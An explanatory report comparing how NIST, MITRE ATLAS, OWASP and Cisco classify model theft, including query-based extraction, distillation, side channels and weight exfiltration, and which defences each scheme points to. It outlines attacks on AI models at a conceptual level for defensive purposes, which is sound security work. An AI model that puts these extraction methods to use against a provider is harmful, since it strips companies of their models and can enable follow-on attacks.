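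After Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated model stealing on commercial services in 2016, researchers used many names for it. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of the subject, lists seven alternatives, including "copy attack", "mimicking attack", "exploratory attack" and "inference attack". The last two are confusing because Barreno and colleagues had already used "exploratory" for any attack that does not alter training, and "inference attack" sounds like membership inference. The survey classes model stealing as a confidentiality attack, along with attacks that recover training data, and treats the stolen model as intellectual property.

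### Microsoft's list of failure modes

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 failures that an attacker causes on purpose, including model stealing, and six that happen by accident. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard wrote the list for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, and revised it after trying it out with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. It is the earliest taxonomy described here with an entry for model stealing, but probably not the first anywhere, since it cites two academic surveys of attacks from 2018.

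In model stealing, number five on the list, attackers recreate a model "by legitimately querying" it. Kumar and colleagues classed this as a loss of confidentiality. Their example is Tramèr and colleagues' copy of a BigML decision tree that predicted whether somebody was a good credit risk.

The list also has a column for whether the attacker breaks the usual technical rules of access. The entry for model stealing is "no", because the thief sends the same kind of request as any customer. The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026 only partly fit this description, since the requests may have looked normal but, according to Anthropic, many came from fraudulent accounts.

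None of the 11 entries covers the contractor who copied the medical company's weight file. The four entries that involve breaking the rules of access are recovering a customer's training data, tampering with a model while someone downloads it, planting a backdoor, and exploiting ordinary software flaws to confuse a system. Kumar and colleagues had noticed that developers and lawyers tended to compare machine-learning failures with familiar attacks such as data exfiltration (secretly copying data out of an organisation), and they wanted the list to show how the new failures differed. They probably left out weight theft because it is a form of data exfiltration.

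Microsoft began requiring its engineers to use the list to work through possible threats to a machine-learning system before deploying it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggested also using the list as a source of new entries for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw found in software and hardware. The entry for model stealing would need some rewording first, because it describes an attacker's action rather than a weakness in the system, such as an interface that returns needlessly precise probabilities.

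### How NIST built its taxonomy

NIST wanted a standard vocabulary that would unify these earlier schemes. Vassilev and colleagues reviewed the research literature, talked to experts and drew on their own work. They covered only the most widely studied and currently effective attacks because more than 11,000 papers on the subject had appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

They describe each attack along five dimensions. For a competitor who copies the fever tool, these would be:

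| Dimension | Main options | Copying the fever tool |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative | Predictive |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise, or misuse (generative systems only) | Privacy compromise |
| Capability | Control of the training data, inputs, source code or model, or the ability to send queries | Queries |
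| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | Black-box |

Predictive systems, such as the fever tool, sort or score things, while generative systems, such as the chatbot, produce new content. Some of the attacker capabilities NIST lists differ between the two. For generative systems, it adds control of outside resources, such as the web pages the chatbot looks up.

NIST groups attacks largely by the attacker's goal. Its diagram for predictive systems has a separate circle for each goal, with the capabilities an attacker needs around the edge and the attacks attached to them. Some attacks appear in more than one circle, such as model poisoning, which can make a system useless or make it give a particular wrong answer. Model extraction appears only in the privacy circle, attached to the ability to send queries.

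The 2025 edition also has an index that gives each attack a code. Model extraction is NISTAML.031, and the next three codes are for reconstruction, membership inference and property inference, all of which reveal something about the training data.

### Model privacy and data privacy

NIST follows the research literature in classifying model theft as a privacy attack. Under NIST's own FIPS 199, the loss of a secret model would be a loss of confidentiality, and most security specialists would call it that too. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that researchers who study attacks on machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both the secrecy of a model and the secrecy of its training data.

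NIST divides privacy attacks into data privacy attacks, which reveal something about the training data, and model privacy attacks, which reveal something about the model. The stranger who asks about a neighbour's record is attacking data privacy, and the competitor who solves for the fever tool's weights is attacking model privacy. NIST adds in a footnote that if a leaked model later exposes individuals, for instance through identity theft, that may count as a further privacy event. The contractor's theft of a model that had memorised consultation notes could therefore harm both model privacy and data privacy.

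It is reasonable to keep the two attacks together, because both take secret information and can use the same interface. But a privacy officer who reads "privacy compromise" will probably think of patient data, and may not realise that the category includes theft of a trade secret that contains no personal data.

The shared heading can also mislead someone looking for a defence. NIST discusses defences against all these attacks together and begins with differential privacy, which protects training records but not the model. NIST suggests defending against extraction by limiting queries, looking for suspicious ones and designing systems that leak less through side channels. It warns that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around all three.

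### What NIST counts as extraction

NIST describes the goal of model extraction as learning about a model's architecture and parameters by sending it queries. Vassilev and colleagues describe three methods. An attacker can calculate the weights directly, as with the fever tool. An attacker can also use machine learning to choose more informative queries, so that fewer are needed. The third method is to use a side channel, such as the electromagnetic signals that Batina and colleagues measured. Researchers have also used Rowhammer, an attack that accesses memory so intensively that it disturbs neighbouring cells, to help extract an image-recognition network.

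Side-channel attacks don't fit NIST's definition well, because an attacker holding a probe next to a chip is doing more than sending queries. Distillation is harder to classify, because a competitor doesn't need to learn the original model's architecture or weights. A strict reading of the definition excludes distillation, even though AI companies complained about it more than any other kind of model theft in 2026.

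A looser reading of NIST's description would include a good student model. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker who can't recover the exact model can still build a "functionally equivalent" one, which they describe as a different model that achieves similar performance. But Jagielski and colleagues, whose work they cite, use that term for a copy that gives the same output on every possible input. NIST's description mixes up accuracy and fidelity, so it doesn't specify how close a copy has to be to count as extraction.

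### Weight theft falls outside

NIST's taxonomy deliberately excludes some model thefts. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. They omit attacks that look more like ordinary cyberattacks, including attacks on the platforms that run the models, leaving those to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies.

A contractor who uses a password to copy a model's weights from a storage server is carrying out an ordinary cyberattack. He doesn't need to know anything about machine learning, and he could steal a payroll file the same way. NIST's taxonomy covers his goal, since its description of a privacy compromise includes leaking a model's weights, but it doesn't cover his method. It also limits privacy compromises to the deployment stage, which would exclude the theft if he had copied the weights from a training server.

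NIST's taxonomy covers someone who steals a model's weights only once he has them. If he uses them to look for inputs that fool the model, NIST would class him as a white-box attacker, and the taxonomy describes in detail what such attackers can do. Someone who relied on NIST alone could therefore prepare for the consequences of a weight theft but would find no entry for the theft itself.

This division of labour is sensible if the reader also uses a conventional taxonomy, since most ways of stealing a weight file are old. The risk is that people use the NIST list alone. If the medical company's staff checked their defences only against that list, they might limit queries carefully but never check who can read the weight file.

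NIST's taxonomy isn't perfectly consistent about which kinds of model theft it includes. It counts using Rowhammer to recover some of a model's weights as model extraction, although Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness in memory chips and has nothing to do with statistics. Yet it excludes using a stolen password to copy all the weights.

### Generative models and supply chains

Vassilev and colleagues published the previous edition in January 2024, although its title says 2023. Its section on generative AI had a heading for data extraction but none for model extraction. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues reported recovering the width and last layer of commercial language models. The 2025 edition cites that result in a short passage on model extraction from generative systems. A taxonomy built from the research literature tends to add an attack after someone publishes it, but companies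 may have to deal with the attack sooner.

The index of Vassilev and colleagues' NIST report lists model extraction only for predictive systems, even though the report includes it in the diagram of attacks on generative systems and in the passage about Carlini and colleagues. This is probably an oversight, because Vassilev and colleagues also name model extraction as an attack that applies to both. NIST's web page for the report has noted an error in the index since June 2025, but that error is on the page before the one where the missing entry belongs. Anyone who needs a code for theft from a chatbot has to use the one for predictive systems.

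NIST also drew the boundary differently in the two editions. In the earlier one, Vassilev and colleagues distinguished attacks through a model's public interface from attacks on the platform that hosts it. In the later one, they distinguish attacks that exploit the statistical properties of machine learning from more conventional attacks. The contractor falls outside the boundary in both editions, but the change seems to matter for some supply-chain attacks.

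The earlier edition had a section on deserialisation, the step in which a program loads a saved file. The malicious Pickle files exploited this step. The new edition drops the section and discusses two supply-chain attacks in detail, data poisoning and model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues still call the other supply-chain risks critical, but they limit the taxonomy to risks that depend on how machine learning works.

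As a result, NIST's supply-chain category covers manipulation but not theft. It includes planting a backdoor in the medical company's base model, but not using a tampered software library to send the company's weights to an outsider, because that attack leaves the model unchanged and steals it with conventional code. Supply chain is also the only one of the index's five headings named after a route of attack instead of a violation.

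### How MITRE built ATLAS

ATLAS is organised around attackers' behaviour. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its much larger catalogue of methods that intruders use against computer networks. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and profiles of 178 attacker groups in the part of the October 2026 release that covers company networks.

Both catalogues consist of tactics and techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes a tactic as the "why" of a step and a technique as the "how". For example, sending a file out over the network is a technique for the tactic of exfiltration. Tactics are goals for a single stage of an attack, so they are narrower than the goals in NIST's classification. ATLAS counts gaining access to a model as a tactic, though attackers seek that access as a step toward a further goal.

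When MITRE ATLAS (2021) launched, 14 of its 16 tactics came directly from ATT&CK. The two new tactics covered gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one, for instance by building a copy to practise on. ATLAS also had 13 case studies, each listing the techniques used in an incident or a researchers' test, in the order the attacker used them. NIST cites one in which people submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and the service misclassified them.

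ATLAS changes faster than NIST's taxonomy. It had 30 techniques at its launch and 66 by September 2025, not counting sub-techniques, and Vectra AI counted 84 two months later. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates every month. It also describes a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase that helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns language models and AI agents.

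The companies that contribute to ATLAS are also the most likely to see attacks, which should help keep it current. But victims can withhold their cases, and a company might prefer not to disclose that its weights were stolen. The number of case studies for a technique is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers use it.

In 2025, MITRE began grading techniques by strength of evidence, which NIST's codes do not do. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. The stronger grades are "demonstrated" and "realized", with "realized" reserved for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. These grades make it easier for a company to prioritize known dangers over laboratory results.

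### The ATLAS entries for model theft

Five entries matter most for model theft:

| Entry | Number | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | AML.T0040 | AI Model Access |
| Extract AI Model | AML.T0024.002 | Exfiltration |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | AML.T0025 | Exfiltration |
| Create Proxy AI Model | AML.T0005 | AI Attack Staging |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | AML.T0048.004 | Impact |

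To copy a model through queries, an attacker first needs access to its interface. *AI Model Inference API Access*, an ATLAS entry reproduced in MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, uses the phrase "legitimate access" in its definition, as Microsoft's list did. The attacker may be a paying customer who has so far done nothing wrong.

ATLAS places model copying under Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024). According to MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, this technique also includes attacks that reveal training data, such as membership inference and model inversion. MITRE groups model theft with data disclosure because the information leaves through the same interface in both cases, whereas NIST groups them because both violate privacy. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the technique as "realized", but that label covers the whole group and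 doesn't prove that attackers have used every method in it.

MITRE ATLAS's sub-technique *Extract AI Model* suits distillation better than NIST's definition does. It describes an attacker who collects the model's answers and trains a separate model on them to mimic its behaviour. The aim is a functional copy, and the description doesn't mention architecture or parameters. It is an awkward fit for the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which recovered a single layer rather than a functional copy. NIST's definition clearly covers that attack, though it fits distillation poorly.

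ATLAS has an entry that covers the contractor's theft. PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via Cyber Means* defines the technique as taking AI artefacts or other information "via traditional cyber means". This technique also has the grade "realized". The entry is very short and refers readers to ATT&CK for details. Like NIST, MITRE has in effect left the mechanics of weight theft to a conventional taxonomy, but unlike NIST, it includes weight theft in its own catalogue and tells readers where to look next.

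The ATLAS entry Create Proxy AI Model covers what the literature often calls a substitute model. One way to make a proxy is to copy a private model through queries. In the copy of ATLAS kept by the threat-sharing project MISP, the description of this method matches the one for Extract AI Model almost word for word. The two differ only in purpose, since extraction is meant to avoid fees or steal intellectual property and a proxy is meant to prepare another attack. Jagielski and colleagues drew the same distinction between theft and reconnaissance, but it means that someone who sees only the queries can't tell which entry applies.

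Older records may name this technique differently. A 2024 copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, lists it as Create Proxy ML Model, and MITRE has since replaced "ML" with "AI" throughout. Numbers are a safer way to refer to ATLAS entries than names.

MITRE D3FEND's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* concerns economic harm to the organisation whose property is stolen. It covers a model stolen by either route, since a thief with a working copy no longer has to pay for the service. It also covers costly training data. If the contractor had taken the consultation notes and left the model, the company's loss could still go under this entry, but the patients' loss would not.

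### One theft, several techniques

A competitor might collect answers from a company's chatbot and train a rival model on them. NIST's taxonomy treats this as one attack with one code, if it counts as extraction at all. ATLAS treats it as a sequence of steps: the competitor gains access to the interface (AML.T0040), extracts the model (AML.T0024.002) and deprives the company of income (AML.T0048.004). A fuller record would add earlier steps, such as setting up false accounts.

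If the competitor then uses the copy to find a question that makes the chatbot give dangerous advice, ATLAS treats this as part of the same sequence. The copy is now also a proxy (AML.T0005), and the next step is Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). The ATLAS record mainly shows how the theft and the later attack are connected. NIST would record the later attack separately, as an attack on the chatbot's integrity, and its codes would not link it to the theft.

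NIST's dimensions are more useful to a researcher comparing defences, who needs to know what an attack violates and what access it requires. The ATLAS sequence is more useful to the medical company's security team, because the team can interrupt the competitor at any step. It could check new accounts, limit queries or watch for the finished product on the market. D3FEND is meant to match attacks with defences, but it would not help the team much yet. It reproduces the ATLAS entries for extraction and intellectual-property theft but has not linked them to the files, accounts or network traffic that a defender could protect.

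Thefts are harder to count when each is recorded as a sequence of techniques, as in ATLAS. Suppose an industry group collects reports of ten models copied through queries and ten stolen weight files. With NIST's codes, it would record at most ten thefts, because the weight files have no code. With ATLAS, it would record three techniques for each copied model and two for each stolen file, or 50 entries for 20 thefts. Counting only the entries for AI Intellectual Property Theft would give the correct total of 20, but that technique also covers stolen training data, so one report of a stolen dataset would raise the count to 21.

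## How OWASP made model theft a category and then merged it

In 2023 OWASP drew up two lists of the ten most important AI security risks, one for machine learning in general and one for applications built on language models. Model theft had its own entry in both. OWASP dropped that entry from the 2025 edition of the language-model list and moved model copying into a broader entry on excessive use, called Unbounded Consumption, where it remains in the 2026 edition. A separate OWASP project, the AI Exchange, instead splits model theft into three entries.

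### What a list of ten can hold

CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* describes the list as a parallel to OWASP's original Top 10 for web applications. Such lists help developers decide which risks to deal with first, so OWASP ranks the entries and stops at ten. To add a risk, OWASP must therefore drop one or merge two, a constraint MITRE doesn't face when it adds techniques to ATLAS.

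An attack's absence from a top ten is hard to interpret. An attack missing from a full taxonomy is either outside its scope or was overlooked, but the voters on a top ten may simply have thought that ten other things were more urgent. OWASP calls the language-model list intentionally incomplete and recommends it for quick awareness of the main concerns.

### Two definitions of model theft

The Machine Learning Security Top 10, which has remained a draft, listed model theft fifth and described it as an attacker gaining access to a model's parameters. That description covers both the contractor who copied the medical company's weight file and the attacker who worked out the fever tool's weights from three queries, since both end up with the parameters. The description fits distillation less well, because a student model has its own parameters.

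OWASP's first list for language-model applications put model theft last, as LLM10. The entry covered anyone who gained unauthorised access to a model and took it, copied it, or extracted enough to build a functional equivalent. Its examples included a break-in at a company's model repository, a leak by an employee, and the collection of answers through an API. It therefore covered both the contractor's theft and the competitor's harvesting of the chatbot's answers. This is broader than NIST's definition, which leaves out the contractor's theft, while ATLAS divides the two thefts among several techniques.

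The broad entry named the loss clearly but didn't give developers a single fix. The company has to control who can read its storage server to stop the contractor, and limit or monitor customers' queries to stop the competitor.

### Grouping by weakness instead of loss

OWASP released the 2025 edition in November 2024. Only three categories from 2023 remained unchanged, according to AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026). *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions*, by the security company SecureLayer7, reports that OWASP merged Model Theft, Model Denial of Service and two other entries into other categories. It describes the changes as a way to remove overlap and focus on the most significant risks.

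OWASP's new entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, gives a more specific reason for the grouping. Attacks that interrupt a service, run up its owner's bills or clone its model "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability". The vulnerability is that an application lets users make excessive and uncontrolled inferences (runs of the model to produce an answer).

This grouping is sensible for a developer because the same defense helps against different attacks. Suppose the medical company sets no limit on requests. A vandal could send so many that patients get no answer. Somebody with a grudge could send fewer but longer requests and leave the company with an enormous cloud bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". A competitor could collect answers to train a student model. A limit on requests would help against all three.

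But a limit that keeps the service running may do little to prevent copying. Suppose the company's servers can answer 1,000 questions a minute and each customer is allowed 500. A single vandal can no longer use up all the capacity, but a competitor can still collect 10,000 answers in 20 minutes. If the company cut the limit to 20 questions a day, collecting them would take 500 days, but an insurer that checks hundreds of claims a day could no longer use the service for them all.

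An attacker who runs up a company's cloud bill costs it money with every request, but a distiller with a paid account pays for every answer, so the company's income rises while the distiller copies its model. An alarm set to detect losses wouldn't detect the copying.

### What the merged entry covers and what it misses

Three of the seven examples in the 2025 entry concern theft. The first is model extraction through an API, in which an attacker collects enough outputs to copy part of a model or build a substitute, or "shadow model". The second is functional model replication, or distillation, in which an attacker uses the target's answers to fine-tune another model. OWASP says this gets around traditional query-based extraction, but distillation also requires queries, so the boundary between the two examples is unclear.

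The third example is a side-channel attack that harvests weights and architectural details by exploiting the application's input filtering. This description is odd because getting a forbidden question past a filter has little to do with side channels as researchers use the term, and it doesn't expose the weights. It is also unclear why such an attack would need excessive use.

The definition works best for a large distillation campaign. It works less well for other thefts:

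| Theft from the medical company | Excessive use? | Advice in the 2025 entry that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor collects 200,000 answers from one account in a week | Yes | Limits on requests, monitoring |
| The competitor collects them from 500 accounts in a month | Not in any one account | Monitoring, if the company compares accounts |
| A rival collects 1,000 answers on one narrow subject | Hardly | Very little |
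| The contractor copies the weight file | No queries at all | Restricted access to stored models |

In the second row, each account asks only about 13 questions a day, as a worried patient might. To find the campaign, the company would have to look for coordination between accounts, as Anthropic did, and coordination can occur at any volume. Extraction with very few queries mostly threatens simpler models such as the fever tool, and a list for language-model applications doesn't cover those models.

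The last row is the strangest because the entry gives advice against a kind of theft it doesn't describe. OWASP recommends strict access controls on model repositories and training environments, an inventory of the models in use, and approval procedures for deploying them. Its references include an account of how Meta's LLaMA leaked and RAND's report on securing weights. The advice and references look like remnants of the old Model Theft entry. A developer who reads only the definition will conclude that the risk comes from customers, and will miss the measures elsewhere on the page that might have stopped the contractor.

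OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption" entry offers a better defense against the last-layer attack by Carlini and colleagues, which it cites. OWASP advises developers to restrict access to log-probabilities and token biases, the two features the attack exploited. These restrictions would also hinder an attacker who stayed within every quota, so parts of the entry cover more than excessive use.

### The 2026 ranking

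OWASP (2026) posted the next edition on a page dated 3 August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new order and the changes since 2025:

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 |
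| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 |

Unbounded Consumption rose four places, more than any other risk, for reasons that have little to do with theft. Practitioners now worry more about exhausted resources and high costs, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Invicti reports that OWASP rewrote the entry around "cost asymmetry", in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation. Models that reason at length before answering or are connected to tools make this easier, because one request can set off many operations.

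The entry still covers model copying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the entry's definition includes the theft of intellectual property through model cloning. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's reading of the document, also lists model extraction, along with service disruption and denial of wallet. But the new emphasis suits distillation even less than the old one did, because a distiller who pays full price isn't exploiting a cost asymmetry. OWASP now recommends spending caps and limits on tokens as well as requests, and these measures can slow a distiller.

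A diagram in the 2026 edition has the same difficulty. It arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle, and final harms at the centre. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) lists prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning in the outer ring, and the disclosure of confidential data, excessive consumption of resources, and misinformation at the centre. The Top 10 places model theft under excessive consumption of resources, though a stolen model is much more like disclosed data. The outer ring also omits the competitor's route, because someone who asks the chatbot ordinary medical questions needs no injected instruction, compromised supplier or poisoned data.

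OWASP's numbers can also cause confusion because they are ranks that change with each edition, while ATLAS numbers stay with their techniques. "LLM10" meant Model Theft in 2023, Unbounded Consumption in 2025 and Improper Output Handling in 2026, so a security report that refers to an "LLM10 incident" is ambiguous unless it gives the year. OWASP's main page for the list added to the confusion, as it still presented the 2025 edition as the latest when Eric checked it on 12 August.

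### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Practitioners' votes determined the earlier rankings. For 2026, OWASP also used thousands of records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, which identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort.

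Invicti and Help Net Security both report that the vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. In the simplest form, that would be

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

The project leads gave the incidents a low weight because they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh the judgment of the people who do the work. The incidents still moved some risks in the ranking. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose two places.

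OWASP can't simply have averaged the two sets of ranks, though. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine both report that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. It was therefore eleventh at best on incidents, so its weighted average was at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti, the vote and the incidents fully agreed on only one risk, sensitive information disclosure. If it was second on both, its average was 2, and it should have taken first place. Perhaps OWASP averaged scores that also reflected how far ahead each risk was, or the project leads adjusted the result.

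OWASP justified keeping prompt injection at the top by attributing its low number of incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to test with the same data. There may be few recorded incidents because defences stop the attacks, because victims don't notice them, or because few people attempt them. To tell these apart, OWASP would need to know how many attempts companies blocked, and public incident records rarely contain that.

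### Why theft is likely to be undercounted

Incident records are a poor source on model theft in particular. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, but someone distilling a model may use its API exactly as the owner intended, so there may be no flaw to list. One exception is CVE-2019-20634, which OWASP cites in its 2025 entry. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, a flaw that helped researchers copy the filter.

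A database of AI harms has a different gap because users are unlikely to notice a model theft. They complain when a chatbot gives them false information or stops working, but after a theft it works as well as before. A theft may also be missing from the database, as from the ATLAS case studies, because the company that discovered it kept quiet.

Differences in how often incidents are noticed and reported can distort comparisons between them. In a hypothetical year with 100 outages and 100 model thefts, companies notice 90 of the outages and report half of those, so 45 reach a database. They notice only 20 of the thefts and report a quarter of those, so 5 reach it. Outages would then look nine times as common as thefts, even though the two were equally frequent.

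The sorting could make this worse. OWASP's classifiers set aside 1,075 records, about one in seven, because they lacked detail. Reports of theft may be especially likely to lack detail, since a company that describes how its model was copied also helps others copy it. And if the classifiers sorted the remaining records by the list's categories, they would have put a cloned model and an oversized cloud bill in the same category.

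A count of incidents also doesn't reflect their size. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax involved millions of exchanges, but it would count as one incident, the same as a single patient getting a wrong answer from a chatbot. Counting every exchange would be no better, because a long campaign would outweigh everything else. Expert votes can account for size, which is a good reason to give them weight, though the voters probably learned about many thefts from the same incomplete reports.

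### Three entries in the AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange is the source of the threat matrix that separates an attacker's goal from the route to it. Rob van der Veer, a specialist in security standards, founded the Exchange in 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide. It now runs to more than 300 pages, which over 170 selected experts can revise at any time. OWASP contrasts the Exchange's full coverage with "a selected set of issues", such as a top ten. The Exchange also covers all kinds of AI, so it is useful to the owner of the fever tool, unlike the current top ten.

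The Exchange has a separate entry for model theft under each of the matrix's three attack surfaces: use of the running model, the development environment and the system in operation. All three appear where OWASP lists the protections that keep a model out of an attacker's hands:

| Entry in the Exchange | Example at the medical company |
|---|---|
| Model exfiltration | A competitor harvests the chatbot's answers |
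| Direct development-time model leak | The contractor copies the weights from the server used for fine-tuning |
| Direct runtime model leak | An intruder copies them from a machine that answers patients |

The last two thefts have the same result, and the thief may even take an identical file. The separate entries are still useful because different people usually look after the two machines. Without them, a company that has secured the service used by patients might forget the server where its staff experiment.

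The Exchange lists model exfiltration and resource exhaustion, which the top ten combines, as separate input threats. It still connects them by listing rate limiting as a control for both. OWASP explains there that limits should prevent exhaustion and slow down attackers who need many queries, including those who harvest answers to copy a model. Threats don't need to be in the same entry to share a defence, which weakens the case for the merger as a way of classifying attacks.

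The Exchange recommends a limit for each user plus a cap on total use, since attackers may spread their requests over many accounts. But the cap has to leave room for normal demand, so a patient enough distiller can stay below it. OWASP also warns that limits may be unsuitable for safety-critical systems such as medical triage. If the fever tool helped a hospital decide whom to treat first, the hospital might reasonably refuse any limit that could delay an urgent case.

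### From theft to leak and exfiltration

The Exchange used to call these threats "theft", as in "model theft through use". The newer terms imply less about the person responsible. A "leak" can be an accident, such as a backup left on a public server, and the word also fits cases like Meta's LLaMA, which involved no break-in. Companies need to protect their model files even if losing them would not legally count as theft.

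"Exfiltration" describes copying through queries less well, because the competitor never receives the medical company's weights, only answers that the company sends on purpose. The word does avoid the disputed claim that distillation is stealing. But someone who searches the Exchange for "theft" may miss an entry that covers the most publicised kind of model theft.

The choice of terms may matter beyond OWASP. The Exchange has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European security standard intended to support the EU's AI Act. Van der Veer works on both standards. The page counts don't measure the Exchange's influence, since contributed text can be cut before a standard is final. But companies and auditors check standards one requirement at a time, so they are less likely to overlook a separate requirement for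 the development environment than a suggestion near the end of an entry about excessive use.

### Which design suits which reader

A start-up whose chatbot runs on another company's hosted model loses little from the merger. It has no weight file to steal, but its bill for the hosted model can grow sharply overnight. Unbounded Consumption describes this more immediate danger, and the start-up probably wouldn't read 300 pages on every threat to AI. This may be the strongest argument for OWASP's decision, since the list is for people who build applications, many of whom don't own the model they use.

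The medical company has its own weights, so it should use the Exchange to find out what could go wrong. If it relied on the top ten or NIST's taxonomy, it could set careful limits on its chatbot but leave a storage server unguarded. However, the Exchange's complete list doesn't tell a small team where to start. OWASP offers a risk analysis process for narrowing down the threats, but the company has to carry it out itself.

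The merger is harder to defend for ranking threats, which is the main thing a top ten offers. A voter who feared only cloud bills and one who feared only model theft would have supported the same entry. The medical company therefore can't tell from the entry's sixth place whether practitioners consider the theft of its model more urgent than an outage, or whether they think about theft at all.

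## The same attacks sorted under different taxonomies

A company whose model is stolen may have to describe the theft to its own engineers, an insurer, a regulator and an industry group, each of which may use a different taxonomy. Depending on the taxonomy, the same theft can fall under one category, several or none. The choice of category also affects the company's response, because people tend to look for defences listed under the category they chose.

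### Four tests of a classification

A sound classification divides its subject on one basis at a time. Threat lists can mix two when they put "supply chain", a route, next to "theft", an outcome, so that a model stolen through the supply chain fits under both. The OWASP AI Exchange avoids one such mixture by treating goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an AI agent to a new objective, as an impact and not as a separate threat. Attackers usually achieve it through prompt injection, which already has an entry.

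The categories also shouldn't overlap. Overlap does little harm to someone looking for a defence, who can read both entries, but it inflates counts. If 10 of 30 thefts fit two categories and people file them under both, the total comes to 40.

A taxonomy should have a category for every case. Any scheme can achieve this by including a category called "other", and the Exchange's two rows of generic threats to "any asset" serve much the same purpose. A scheme becomes less informative as more cases fall into such categories. Vassilev and colleagues describe NIST's terms and definitions as a starting point and don't claim full coverage for them.

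Finally, people working separately should put the same case in the same place. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they actually did. Suppose two analysts sort 100 incident reports into theft and disclosure, and agree on 70. One calls 50 of the reports theft and the other calls 60 theft, so they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of them. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, well below the raw agreement of 0.7.

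NIST's literature review and OWASP's mix of votes and incident records are both reasonable ways to decide what belongs in a taxonomy, but neither shows whether two security teams would put the same theft in the same category.

A scheme can satisfy the first two tests more easily if it records each feature of an attack separately. Nine labels, four for outcomes and five for routes, can describe 20 combinations, and a tampered package that steals a model can be labelled as both theft and a supply-chain attack. NIST's five dimensions and the Exchange's matrix both work partly like this. However, an attack no longer has one short name, which makes it awkward to include in a top-ten list.

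### Cisco's framework

Cisco, a US maker of networking equipment, also sells software that protects AI systems. Its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies face a collection of partial schemes, and proposes one that combines them. The combined scheme has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them, and 112 subtechniques.

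The framework is meant to cover both attacks on AI systems and harmful things that such systems produce. This makes it broad, but it also classifies some entries by technique and others by outcome. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are kinds of content, such as hate speech, profanity and unauthorised medical advice, and an attacker could produce any of them with several techniques listed elsewhere in the framework.

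Chang and colleagues compare their own framework at Cisco with earlier ones on seven points, including whether each covers a system's whole life cycle, supply chains and multiple cooperating agents. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists get one "yes" each, and otherwise "partial" or "no". Cisco chose the points and assigned the ratings, so the ratings mostly reflect what its staff thought was important. None of the seven points concerns overlap between categories or agreement between users.

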